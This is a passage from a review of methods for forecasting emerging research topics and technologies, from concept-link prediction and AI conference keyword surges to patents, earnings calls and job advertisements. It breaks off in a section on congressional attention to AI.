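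Augur starts with five yearly networks of computer-science topics, in which a link's weight is the number of papers on both topics. It merges these into one network, whose weights measure the pace of collaboration between topics. It then finds every triangle of three linked topics and calculates the triangle's pace as the harmonic mean of its three weights:

pace = 3/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

A harmonic mean is low if any weight is low. Weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so a triangle scores well only if all three topics are coming together. Augur then looks for peaks, which are triangles with a faster pace than any triangle that shares two topics with them. Each peak and its surroundings form a cluster, which Augur trims to its 15 strongest links. Augur also lists active authors and relevant papers to help the user work out what the cluster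 is about.

Salatino scored Augur by matching its clusters with the "ancestors" of the 1,408 test topics. A topic's ancestors are the older topics most closely related to it. For example, the Resource Description Framework, a standard for describing data on the web, entered the literature in 2000, and one cluster in the 1999 network matched its ancestors.

| Network for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
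| 1999 | 86% | 76% |
| 2002 | 82% | 80% |
| 2005 | 71% | 66% |
| 2007 | 28% | 44% |
| 2009 | 9% | 76% |

Augur's early scores are high, but its precision falls sharply after 2005. In 2009 it had 9% precision and 76% recall, which suggests that the list of later topics contained few for it to find, perhaps because the vocabulary used to make the list did not yet include the newest topics. If so, some of the apparent false alarms may have been real topics that nobody had recorded. But the method may instead have worked less well on later research, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

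Even for a correct match, Augur returns only a group of existing topics. A user in 1999 would not have seen the words "Resource Description Framework" and would still have had to work out what new topic was forming. The four methods that Augur outperformed were other ways of dividing a network into clusters, so the comparison doesn't show that Augur would beat a simple rule such as choosing the fastest-growing areas of computer science.

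### From links to citations

Science4Cast and Augur both predict later text, the lowest-ranked outcome in the first section. A paper creates the same link between two concepts whether it reports a breakthrough from combining them, reports that the combination failed, or mentions one of them only in passing. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that a predicted link does not show how important the research is, and suggest predicting citations as a next step.

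In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) forecast citations for pairs of concepts that no paper had yet linked, in optics and quantum physics rather than AI. Their network has 37,960 concepts, with links drawn from 21 million papers. Each link carries the yearly citations of all the papers that mention both concepts. A neural network received 141 features of each unlinked pair, 41 about the network and 100 about citations, and predicted whether the pair would collect at least a set number of citations within three years.

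Gu and Krenn trained the model on concept pairs that were unlinked in 2016, using the citations those pairs had received by 2019. They then tested it on 10 million random pairs that were unlinked in 2019, using citations received by 2022. This is a proper test on later years, except that their list of concepts came from papers up to February 2023. For thresholds from 1 to 200 citations, the AUC was always above 0.8 and mostly above 0.9, and it was 0.948 for 100 citations.

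However, a pair can't collect citations until a paper joins the two concepts. Nearly all of the 10 million pairs had no citations, and the average was 0.029. A model that forecasts only which pairs will become linked would therefore do well on this test. To measure citation forecasting separately, Gu and Krenn kept only pairs that did become linked and tested whether the model could distinguish those with at most five citations from those with at least 100. On later years, the AUC fell to a little over 0.67.

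That is better than chance, so the features carry some information about a pair's impact as well as about whether a link will form. The result is still modest, especially since leaving out the pairs with 6 to 99 citations made the task easier. Citations are also a rough measure of a combination's value, because a pair's count includes every citation of every paper that mentions both concepts. One popular paper can take a pair past 100 even if few readers cared about the combination.

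When Gu and Krenn applied the model to all pairs still unlinked in January 2023, the top forecast was "renewable energy" with "cancer cell". They call this "a very high-risk bet". Both phrases are very common, and a single much-cited paper that happened to mention both could make the forecast come true.

*Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) returns to computer science with a stricter test than its predecessors. It extracted concepts from the papers of three conferences on data mining and information retrieval (CIKM, KDD and SIGIR) and forecast which pairs would first appear together in 2024 or 2025 and collect at least five citations. Its system, MiroGraph, uses several language models to design features, calculate them for each pair and build the final classifier.

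Each method was trained in two ways. In the easier setting, the training pairs came from 2024 and 2025, the same years as the test pairs. In the harder setting, they came from 2022 and 2023, as in a real forecast. Between 28% and 51% of the test concepts in that setting had not appeared in training. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two classes. Half the test pairs were true cases, so guessing would score about 0.50.

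| Conference | Gu and Krenn's method, same years | Gu and Krenn's method, earlier years | MiroGraph, same years | MiroGraph, earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIKM | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| KDD | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| SIGIR | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

MiroGraph did best in every setting, but in the realistic one it was only 0.12 to 0.14 above guessing. More than a third of the false cases were pairs that did become linked but drew fewer than five citations, which makes the test harder than one using random pairs. But the test is still much easier than real use, where successful pairs are rare. Yoon and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of newly linked pairs reach five citations, and most unlinked pairs don't become linked at all.

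### Suggesting ideas to researchers

Krenn and colleagues present forecasting as a first step towards software that suggests research ideas to individual scientists. They did not intend the rankings mainly as a guide for investors or officials. In *Artificial intelligence predicts the future of artificial intelligence research*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, Krenn says the aim is a source of inspiration, "almost like an artificial muse".

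This answers some of the objections. A muse can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, and a link doesn't have to show that a combination works, since finding out is the researcher's job. But it also makes AUC a poor measure of success, because the easiest links to forecast are those that other researchers will make without help. A better measure is whether scientists find the suggestions worth pursuing. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predictable links may not be surprising ones, and propose also looking for pairs with unusual properties in the network.

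Marwitz and colleagues tried this with ten materials scientists, each of whom received suggestions based on their own recent papers.

| Verdict | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 77 |
| Nonsensical or impossible to understand | 99 |
| Already published | 71 |
| Obvious or too general | 36 |
| Unsure | 9 |

The scientists found 26% of the 292 suggestions interesting. One was to combine conventional ceramics with graphene oxide, which might produce materials for batteries. Several scientists first dismissed a suggestion as nonsense but changed their minds after reading a language model's paragraph on how it might work. A language model had also picked out 53 of the suggestions as promising, and the scientists found 24 of those (45%) interesting. Marwitz and colleagues stress that ten people are too few for firm conclusions. There is also no baseline for the 26%, such as the share of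 interesting ideas among random pairs of concepts from the same field.

In a much larger study, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), more than 100 leaders of research groups rated over 4,400 ideas that a language model had written for them. The model based some ideas on pairs of concepts chosen with a network built from 58 million papers, and others on only the titles of papers. The group leaders found the ideas based on the network no more interesting than the others.

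## An early-warning test on AI conference topics

In a June 2026 study, Khanbayov and Kurban looked for whole AI topics that were about to become much bigger, rather than forecasting links between concepts, which produces long lists of pairs, most of which come to nothing. They published the full counts of hits, false alarms and misses, so readers can calculate other measures of success.

The data are 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. ACL specialises in language and CVPR in computer vision, while ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general. The study leaves out workshop papers, although new topics may appear in workshops first.

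### Sudden and gradual growth

Khanbayov and Kurban labelled each paper by its keywords, using a controlled vocabulary to merge different names for the same thing. The merging was incomplete, and their popularity ranking still lists "large language model" and "large language models" as separate topics, along with "diffusion model" and "diffusion models". A topic's count therefore depends heavily on how many labels it includes. In 2025, about 1,296 papers had the single label "large language models", but the study's broader count of language-model papers was 3,720.

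By the broader count, there were fewer than 340 language-model papers a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from almost none before 2021 to about 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement-learning papers increased every year without a surge, from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

Khanbayov and Kurban call the sudden surges "phase transitions" and distinguish them from ordinary growth. Reinforcement-learning papers grew by an average of 31% a year, whereas language-model papers nearly tripled in 2023 and then roughly doubled in each of the next two years. But nine yearly counts per topic are too few to show whether a surge is a different kind of process or just very fast growth, though an early warning would be useful in either case.

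### The four criteria

To find out what precedes a surge, Khanbayov and Kurban examined five cases: transformers, diffusion models, large language models, and two ways of reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, neural radiance fields (NeRF) and Gaussian splatting. The surge came one to three years after the topic first appeared in appreciable numbers, and about two years after on average. They then set four criteria:

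- Recency: the keyword first reached three papers in a year within the past three years.
- Acceleration: its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two yearly intervals.
- Spread: it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- Scale: it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

Suppose a keyword appeared in 4 papers in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 30 in 2022, across three conferences. It meets all four criteria, so the method flags it.

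A topic "explodes" if its highest yearly count in 2023 to 2025 is at least three times its count in 2022. The keyword in the example would need at least 90 papers in one of those years. Only the best year matters, so a topic that tripled in 2023 and then collapsed would still count as exploding. As in most of the tests described so far, the outcome is also measured from text, in this case paper counts.

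### Scoring 223 topics

Khanbayov and Kurban applied the criteria to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022.

| | Exploded | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The three main measures follow directly:

precision = 19/71 ≈ 27%

recall = 19/30 ≈ 63%

base rate = 30/223 ≈ 13.5%

A flagged topic was thus twice as likely to explode as the average topic, and nearly four times as likely as an unflagged one. A random choice of 71 topics would have included nine or ten of the explosions on average, and rarely more than 14, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the 19. The precision is uncertain because there were so few cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 18% to 38%.

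The overall accuracy looks much worse. The method was right about 160 of the 223 topics (19 + 141), or 72%. A forecaster who never raised an alarm would have been right about 193, or 87%, but would have missed every explosion.

Accuracy gives a missed explosion and a false alarm the same weight, but the two seldom cost the same. Let *M* be the cost of missing a topic that explodes, and *F* the cost of looking into one that doesn't. The total costs of three policies are:

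never raise an alarm: 30*M*

look into flagged topics only: 52*F* + 11*M*

look into all 223 topics: 193*F*

Following the flags is better than ignoring them if 19*M* is greater than 52*F*, which means a miss is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. It is better than looking into every topic if 11*M* is less than 141*F*, which means a miss is less than 12.8 times as bad. A research funder deciding which topics to read about for an afternoon could easily be between these limits, where the flags are worth using. An investor who had to put a large sum into every flagged topic probably would not be, because nearly three in four would fall short.

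Khanbayov and Kurban's method has higher recall but lower precision than the FUSE programme's benchmark of 50% recall and 33% precision. On the critical success index, which combines the two measures, the method scores 19/(19 + 52 + 11), or 23%, just under the benchmark's 25%. Klavans and colleagues did considerably better in computing, at about eight times the base rate, but they forecast clusters of papers, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

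### False alarms and misses

Khanbayov and Kurban report that the false alarms were mostly topics that were growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off. Federated learning and causal inference peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 counts. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones, reached 2.1 times. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on recorded data, reached 1.6 times.

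Some of these are failures only because the threshold is three. A researcher who moved into federated learning in 2022 joined a topic whose yearly output more than doubled. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 might turn such cases into successes, but it would also make explosions more common among unflagged topics, so the method's advantage over chance might not improve.

The method's recency criterion excludes older keywords, so it will miss an old subject that revives, as neural networks did in the 2010s. It missed interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, and generative models because both keywords had appeared before 2020. Papers on interpretability rose to 4.4 times their 2022 level, and papers on generative models rose to 4.8 times theirs.

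It is unclear whether the method would have caught the biggest surge, in large language models. Khanbayov and Kurban name several false alarms and misses but none of the 19 successes, and they don't state whether "large language models" was among the 223 topics. The result may depend on the label used. A single keyword that was still rare in 2022 could have met the criteria if it had at least ten papers. The broader group of language-model papers may have been too large, since its count of up to 340 a year was around the limit of 300. Diffusion models seem a likelier success, with about 128 papers in 2022 and almost none two years earlier. Readers can check both cases because the labels and counts are public.

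### How independent the test was

Khanbayov and Kurban state that they set the thresholds using only data from 2017 to 2021, which would make the test out of sample. But they also acknowledge tuning the criteria on five cases, some of which surged during the test period. Language models and diffusion models surged from 2023, and Gaussian splatting emerged as a topic at CVPR only in 2024. Even if every threshold came from the earlier data, they chose what to measure knowing how some topics later fared. The effect may be small, because four simple thresholds leave limited room for overfitting, but the reported precision and recall are probably somewhat too high.

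The requirement of at least ten papers in 2022 matters more for interpreting the results. It is sensible because tiny counts triple easily, but it excludes the faintest signals, so the 63% recall applies only to topics that were already visible in 2022. Gaussian splatting, for example, can't have been among the 223 topics if it emerged only in 2024, so it counts as neither a hit nor a miss.

Eight of the ten topics that the study lists as promising for the coming years had fewer than ten papers in 2023. If Khanbayov and Kurban had run the same test from that year, they would have left out those eight, although all of them grew rapidly over the next two years.

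The paper also reports no momentum baseline, which would pick topics by recent growth alone. The acceleration criterion itself measures momentum and may account for most of the method's success. A fair comparison would take the 71 topics that grew fastest up to 2022 and count how many of the 30 explosions they included. Gracia found that recent growth alone did far better than chance in biomedical research, so a method that only doubles the base rate might not beat a momentum baseline.

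Such baselines take little work to build. *PreScience* (2026), a set of tests for scientific forecasting, includes several baselines for predicting how many papers a topic will have. The simplest predicts the same number for every topic. Another fits a straight line to the topic's monthly paper counts and extends it. Others scale up from the citations that the topic's papers have received or from their authors' records.

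Finally, the test covers only one period, which began weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several of the 30 topics may have exploded as parts of the same wave of work on language models. If so, the 30 results aren't independent, and the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. A test starting in 2018 or 2019 might have given quite different results, but because the data begin in 2017, it would have had little history for calculating the criteria.

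### The topics flagged for 2026 to 2028

Khanbayov and Kurban applied the criteria to the 2025 data, and 126 topics passed. If the earlier precision of 27% held, about 34 of these would explode by 2028. The table below lists the ten they highlight, mainly for their growth between 2024 and 2025. The last column gives the yearly count at which each topic would have tripled.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Needed by 2028 |
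|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models | 0 | 12 | 67 | 201 |
| Reasoning | – | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 1 | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| Agents | 1 | 12 | 51 | 153 |
| Video generation | 4 | 20 | 84 | 252 |
| World models | 4 | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Flow matching | 1 | 30 | 118 | 354 |
| State-space models | 3 | 11 | 42 | 126 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 | 300 |
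| Scaling laws | 10 | 19 | 63 | 189 |

Besides reasoning, the most emphasized topics are multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text; retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up documents before it answers; agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools; and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

The topics on this list were already familiar by 2026, but the list is still useful as a set of public forecasts that others can score. The forecasts are less exact than they look in the table. Khanbayov and Kurban expect reasoning to become a dominant topic, with perhaps 500 or more papers a year. Exactly 500 would be only 2.3 times the 2025 count, which would make the topic a false alarm by their own rule. Agents appear under four overlapping keywords, including "agents" and "LLM agents", which together had more than 150 papers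 in 2025. Anyone scoring the forecast has to decide whether to merge them, which changes both the starting count and the target.

Growth rules like these also let through many candidates that reviewers later reject. Zhou and colleagues applied four automatic growth filters to early research directions in AI, and 125 directions passed. Two researchers then reviewed the evidence for each one and kept 66. Khanbayov and Kurban's list of 126 topics would probably shrink too if specialists reviewed it.

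The growth of the conferences is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to score the forecasts. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that a threshold relative to a topic's own past avoids dependence on the growth of the field, but it doesn't. According to ICLR (2026), the conference accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, up from 3,704 the year before, a rise of 45%. If all five conferences grew at that rate for three years, their output would triple:

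1.45³ ≈ 3.0

Every topic that merely kept its share of papers would then count as an explosion. Growth may well slow, but a fair score in 2028 will require either the base rate for those years or a rule based on shares.

### First results from 2026

There is already some evidence for two of the five conferences, ICLR and CVPR. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) sorted 5,410 ICLR posters into broad, overlapping categories. Agents and their security accounted for 28.3%, multimodal work for 25.8%, and reasoning for 24.6%. These are clearly major subjects, but without 2025 figures, the analysis can't show how fast they grew. Its count of 1,533 agent posters also isn't comparable with Khanbayov and Kurban's 51 agent papers from the five conferences in 2025, because a broad category includes far more than a keyword does.

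*The Map of CVPR 2026* (2026) is more helpful because it searches titles and abstracts for each idea in the same way across three years. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of main-programme papers mentioning multimodal work rose from 10% to 21%, and the share mentioning vision-language models, which work with both images and text, rose from 7% to 17%. This fits the forecast for multimodal language models. CVPR's *Technical Program* also fits it, listing multimodal learning among the areas with the most submissions. Video generation belongs to another of those areas. State-space models, a proposed alternative to transformers for processing long sequences, look less promising, since only 1.2% of all CVPR papers in 2026 (about 60) mentioned them.

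Even those 60 can't be compared with the 126 that state-space models would need, because searches of abstracts find many more papers than keywords do. Khanbayov and Kurban counted about 38 papers on Gaussian splatting at CVPR in 2025, while *The Map of CVPR 2026* found it in 6.5% of that year's main programme. The two figures would agree only if CVPR had accepted fewer than 600 papers, and it accepts thousands. A keyword count can still track growth if it misses the same proportion every year, but the final scoring will have to use the original labels.

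The CVPR figures also show how short a surge can be. NeRF was one of the five cases on which Khanbayov and Kurban modelled their criteria. In 2024 it appeared in 5.2% of main-programme papers, compared with 2.0% for Gaussian splatting. A year later Gaussian splatting was well ahead, and by 2026 NeRF was down to 1.1%. Someone who spotted NeRF early and spent two years building a research group around it could have had the group ready just as other researchers were dropping the topic.

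Reinforcement learning had one of the sharpest rises of 2026, but the criteria could not have flagged it. It was too old for the recency criterion and, with over 1,000 papers a year, too big for the limit on scale. The topic, which was the study's example of gradual growth, stayed near 1% of CVPR's main programme through 2025, then jumped to 6.6% as researchers began using it to refine vision models after their initial training. At ICLR, uses of the keyword, with or without capitals, rose by 175%, from 436 in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* to 1,200 in its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, while submissions grew by 70%.

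## Patents, earnings calls and job advertisements as signs of which technologies spread

Conference papers show what researchers are working on, but investors and labour ministries usually want to know which technologies companies will use and which skills they will pay for. Patents, company statements and job advertisements are closer to those outcomes. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) combined all three in *The Diffusion of New Technologies* to follow 1,286 technologies from American patents into 51 million job advertisements.

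### From patent phrases to job advertisements

The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They collected the two-word phrases in about three million patents that US inventors applied for between 1976 and 2014. They dropped phrases already in ordinary use before 1970, and phrases whose patents had together received fewer than 1,000 citations, adjusted for field and year. This left 36,563 phrases.
2. They looked up each phrase on Wikipedia. If the page had a section such as "applications" or "types", they counted the phrase as a technology. If it had one such as "symptoms" or "mitigation", they did not. This removed "greenhouse gases", for example, and left 4,277 phrases.
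3. They dated each phrase's emergence to the first year in which it reached 100 patents, weighted by citations, and then grew by at least 10% a year for five years. The 1,899 phrases that passed formed 1,286 technologies.
4. They searched for these phrases in 321,373 earnings calls from 2002 to 2019 and in about 200 million online job advertisements, mostly from 2010 to 2019.

Earnings calls are quarterly conference calls in which executives of listed companies present results and answer investors' questions. Kalyani and colleagues treat frequent mentions in these calls as a sign that a technology matters to business, and they focus mainly on the 276 technologies with more than 100 mentions. Reviewers later rejected 63 of these, including "adverse event", but removing them barely changed the main results.

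Job advertisements are also text, but a company that places one usually intends to hire someone. In a check of 1,000 advertisements, 80% of the mentions of a technology concerned work that the new employee would do. This rose to 91% when the researchers ignored the first and last 50 words, where companies tend to describe themselves. The advertisements don't show whether anyone got the job, or how many other jobs the technology eliminated.

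### Where the jobs went, and how fast

For each technology, Kalyani and colleagues identified the urban areas that produced most of its early patents. Silicon Valley and the large cities between Boston and Washington account for 56% of these pioneer locations for the 276 most discussed technologies. To see how jobs spread from there, the researchers calculated a relative share for each of 917 urban areas:

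relative share = area's share of the technology's advertisements / area's share of all advertisements

If a technology's jobs were spread evenly, every area would have a relative share of 1. The researchers measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of these shares by their mean. This measure starts at about 8.3 in the year a technology emerges and falls by 0.153 a year, so it would reach zero after 54 years. Comparing older technologies with younger ones, instead of each technology with its own past, gives 82 years for the 276 technologies. Both figures are extrapolated from ten years of job advertisements.

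Jobs that involve using a technology spread more than twice as fast as jobs in researching, developing or producing it. The skills required change slowly. An estimated 57% of the jobs require a college degree in the year the technology emerges, and 50% still do 30 years later, compared with about 30% of Americans who had a degree in 2015. These patterns could help a regional planner forecast where jobs in an established technology will spread, but they don't help anyone choose the technology.

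The table below gives the number of advertisements for some of the technologies that executives and investors mentioned most.

| Technology | Emergence in patents | Job advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1982 | 1,752,726 |
| Facial recognition | 1986 | 25,109 |
| Machine learning | 1992 | 491,252 |
| Smartphone | 2001 | 910,856 |
| Augmented reality | 2006 | 20,537 |
| Self-driving car | 2007 | 18,641 |

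Machine learning was among the most mentioned technologies, along with cloud computing and smartphones. New York produced 24% of its early patents, Seattle 13%, San Jose 12% and San Francisco 9%. Machine learning patents took off in 1992, two decades before deep learning won the 2012 image-recognition contest, so the date would have been little help to an investor trying to predict when a boom would come. The job advertisements can't show when hiring took off, because the main data begin in 2010.

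Companies can discuss a technology often while advertising few jobs that involve it. Self-driving cars came up in more earnings calls than any other technology that emerged in 2007, but they had only about an eighth of the average number of job advertisements across the 276 technologies.

### Technologies chosen after they succeeded

Across all 1,286 technologies, the number of mentions in earnings calls explains 57% of the variation in the number of job advertisements, with both on a logarithmic scale. Kalyani and colleagues compared totals over overlapping periods, so the correlation doesn't show that the mentions came first or could have predicted the advertisements.

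Studying only the technologies that spread creates a selection problem. Suppose companies begin talking about 100 new technologies and 20 of them spread. A researcher who looks back from those 20 will find early talk in every case, and would find the same if 90 had spread, or only 5. To learn how often technologies fail to spread after early talk, the researcher has to start with all 100.

Every filter in the diffusion study uses information from after a technology emerged. The citations run to 2018, the Wikipedia pages describe technologies that people later thought worth an article, and the list of 276 depends on earnings calls up to 2019. The emergence date requires five further years of growth and a moving average that includes two years on either side, so dating the smartphone's emergence to 2001 required patents filed up to 2008, the year after Apple released the iPhone.

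The list includes less successful technologies. Only about one in five had more than 100 mentions in earnings calls, and those with fewer than ten, such as suction filtration, averaged 1,165 job advertisements. The list therefore gives some idea of how unevenly success is distributed among technologies with a sustained rise in patents. But even the obscure ones met the criteria for citations, growth and a Wikipedia page, so phrases that drew brief excitement and then disappeared are mostly missing.

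None of this undermines the study's findings on its intended subject, how successful technologies spread. A forecasting test would need a different list, such as every new technical phrase in 2010 earnings calls, and a count of how many had led to substantial hiring by 2019.

### Breakthrough patents

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) identifies important inventions among nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. It does so without relying on citations, which the US patent office recorded consistently only from 1947. The paper counts a patent as important if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, so the measure requires hindsight by definition.

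The first step is to measure how similar two patents are. Each word in a patent receives a weight:

weight = word's share of the patent's text × log(*N*/(1 + *n*))

Here *N* is the number of patents granted before the earlier of the two, and *n* is the number of those that contain the word. This version of TF-IDF ignores later usage. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later appeared in tens of thousands of patents. Ordinary TF-IDF would give the phrase little weight because so many patents contain it, whereas this version gives it a high weight because few patents before Tesla's did.

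The similarity of two patents, *ρ*, runs from 0 if they share no words to 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Importance is then a ratio:

*q* = *FS*/*BS* = (sum of *ρ* with later patents)/(sum of *ρ* with earlier patents)

*FS* is forward similarity and *BS* is backward similarity. The main version compares a patent with those filed in the five years before it and the ten years after it. A patent whose similarities add up to 200 with earlier patents and 800 with later ones scores 4. A routine patent in an established field might have sums of 500 and 1,000 and score 2. After adjusting for differences between years, Kelly and colleagues call the top 10% of patents breakthroughs.

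The measure works fairly well as a tool for historians. Kelly and colleagues tested it on about 250 famous patents, which on average ranked above 74% of all patents, compared with 54% when ranked by citations. Most of that gap disappears after adjusting for the year, which brings the figures to 78% for the measure and 75% for citations. The measure also ranks some patents far too low, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

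The measure can't be used to identify a breakthrough on the day an inventor files the patent. There are no later patents to compare it with, so *FS* is zero whether the idea is a future breakthrough or useless. Only *BS* is available, and a low *BS* shows that a patent is unusual, which is also true of many dead ends.

Kelly and colleagues also tested a shorter wait, calculating importance from only one or five years of later patents and then looking at citations after that period. A patent at the 90th percentile of importance went on to receive 20% to 25% more citations than one at the median, after allowing for the citations each already had. This makes the measure a quicker guide to influence than citations alone. But the same difference in importance goes with an increase of only 0.23% to 0.47% in a patent's financial value, estimated from how the owner's share price moved when the patent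 office granted the patent.

Kelly and colleagues also report that productivity grows faster in the ten years after a rise in the number of breakthroughs. An increase of one standard deviation goes with 0.5 to 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Nobody could have used the breakthrough index to forecast most of that growth, because identifying the breakthroughs requires patents from most of the same ten years.

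### Predicting industrial patents with ResearchFlow

Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2020), in *ResearchFlow*, tested a system whose forecasts use only earlier documents. The system comes from the same research group as Augur. For each computer science topic, it counts the papers and patents published each year, separately for universities and companies. The data cover about 5,000 topics in 3.5 million papers and 2 million patents from 1990 to 2018.

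The test used every five-year period in which a topic had fewer than ten patents, which gave 9,776 cases. A neural network used the four counts from each period to predict whether companies would obtain more than 50 patents on the topic in the next ten years. ARBITER's forecasts covered only three years. The scores below come from Salatino and colleagues' later summary of the work.

| Information used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
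|---|---|---|---|
| University papers | 65.2% | 64.2% | 64.6% |
| Company papers | 79.1% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Company patents | 74.1% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Company papers and patents | 81.7% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| All four counts | 83.2% | 86.1% | 84.6% |

Company papers alone predicted the outcome slightly better than company patents alone, even though the outcome was a count of company patents. Adding the other three counts to company patents raised F1 by more than nine points. This is good evidence that papers contain information about industrial interest that early patents lack. The choice of method mattered less, since logistic regression, a much simpler technique, reached an F1 of 82.5% with the same four counts.

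These scores probably overstate how well the system would do in practice. Like ARBITER's developers, Salatino and colleagues used cross-validation, and they do not describe splitting the data by topic or date. One topic can supply several overlapping cases. For example, if a topic had few patents throughout the late 1990s, the periods 1995 to 1999 and 1996 to 2000 both count as cases, and the ten-year outcomes that follow them share nine years. The model could be trained on one of these cases and tested on the other.

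They also don't report the base rate, so it is hard to say how much of the 84.6% reflects skill. If half of the cases were successes, a forecaster who always predicted success would have an F1 of 67%. Because the outcome needs ten years of data, no test case can start later than the end of 2008, before the deep learning boom.

Salatino and colleagues dated a topic's emergence in each collection to the tenth document on it. University papers came first for about 90% of topics, on average 5.6 years before company papers and 6.7 years before company patents. The standard deviations were 5.6 and 7.4 years, so the averages are a poor guide to any single topic. The dates also depend on the size of each collection. There were over four times as many university papers as company papers, so a topic would tend to reach ten university papers first even if both groups took it up at the same time.

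The order was different when Salatino and colleagues compared trends. For each topic, they shifted one series against another to find the delay at which the two matched best. Among the 327 topics with a strong match between university and company papers, company papers led by an average of 1.8 years. For Bluetooth, they led by a year. The researchers suggest that academics respond quickly when companies take up a subject, while companies often ignore academic trends. But they chose each delay after looking at the whole series, so some of the matches may be due to chance.

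A patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. Companies patent some ideas to block competitors and others in case they prove useful. ResearchFlow therefore predicts industrial interest in a technology rather than its commercial spread.

### Talk of AI and AI staff

The period since late 2022 offers a large test of whether companies talk about AI before they use it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the number of sentences about AI in earnings calls rose more than fivefold, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality*. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) searched about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 US companies for statements about productivity. AI's share of these statements rose from 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6% in the last quarter of 2025, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

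About 95% of the sentences on AI and productivity were about the future, compared with 74% of those on productivity that did not mention AI. If the 95% share held at the end of 2025, fewer than one in a hundred sentences about productivity described gains that AI had already produced. The economists concluded that the talk reflects investment, experiments and expectations more than current results. Executives may also be more optimistic than the people who have to organise the work. In a survey reported by CIO Dive, 28% of senior executives strongly agreed that their companies' job designs were ready for AI, compared with 13% of heads of human resources.

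In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) tested whether companies follow through on their stated plans to invest in AI. AI washing means making exaggerated or false claims about such investment. Li used language models to measure "AI talk" and "AI walk" for US listed companies from 2016 to 2024. AI talk is what executives said on earnings calls about plans to invest in AI within the company, and AI walk is the AI expertise of its workforce, as shown in employees' résumés.

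Li compared each company with its own past and found that companies that talked more about AI than they used to did not go on to build up more AI expertise, even over several years. A company's AI expertise did predict how many AI patents it would obtain and how influential they would be. Companies that talked about AI without hiring for it produced fewer and weaker AI patents.

This is consistent with the strong correlation Kalyani and colleagues found between earnings calls and job advertisements, because they compared technologies across the whole economy, while Li compared what individual companies said with what they did. Executives can be right that machine learning matters to business while exaggerating their own company's involvement in it. Earnings calls may therefore help to identify important technologies but still be a poor guide to which companies will adopt them.

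Li's measure of adoption relies on résumés, so it misses companies that buy AI software or pay for access to another firm's model without employing any specialists. Li defines talk as plans to develop AI in-house, which makes the comparison fair for those plans but less informative about ordinary use. Most of the period also came before ChatGPT made such use easy.

Investors give executives a reason to talk about AI even when they have no firm plans for it. Li found that talking about AI raised companies' share prices in the short run but the gain later reversed, whereas companies that built up AI expertise had large, lasting gains. Hiring specialists costs far more than mentioning AI on a call, which probably helps explain why hiring was the better predictor.

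## Who leads attention to AI in the US Congress

If public discussion or news coverage draws legislators' attention to AI, it might give early notice of AI laws. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared both with what members of the US Congress posted about AI on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019.

### Three groups and three frames

Schiff collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, along with all tweets about AI by members of Congress and all *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. The 612 members who tweeted posted about 1.1 million times, and only about one tweet in 750 concerned AI. Of these members, 291 mentioned it at least once.

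Schiff then sorted the texts by issue frame, the aspect of a subject that a text emphasises, using a word list for each frame. The innovation frame covers economic growth and business, with words such as "invest" and "startup"; the ethics frame covers social harms and rights, with words such as "bias" and "privacy"; and the competition frame covers rivalry between countries, with terms such as "China" and "arms race". A text belongs to a frame if it contains at least one term from that frame's list, so one text can belong to all three.

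| Source | AI texts | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Congressional tweets | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

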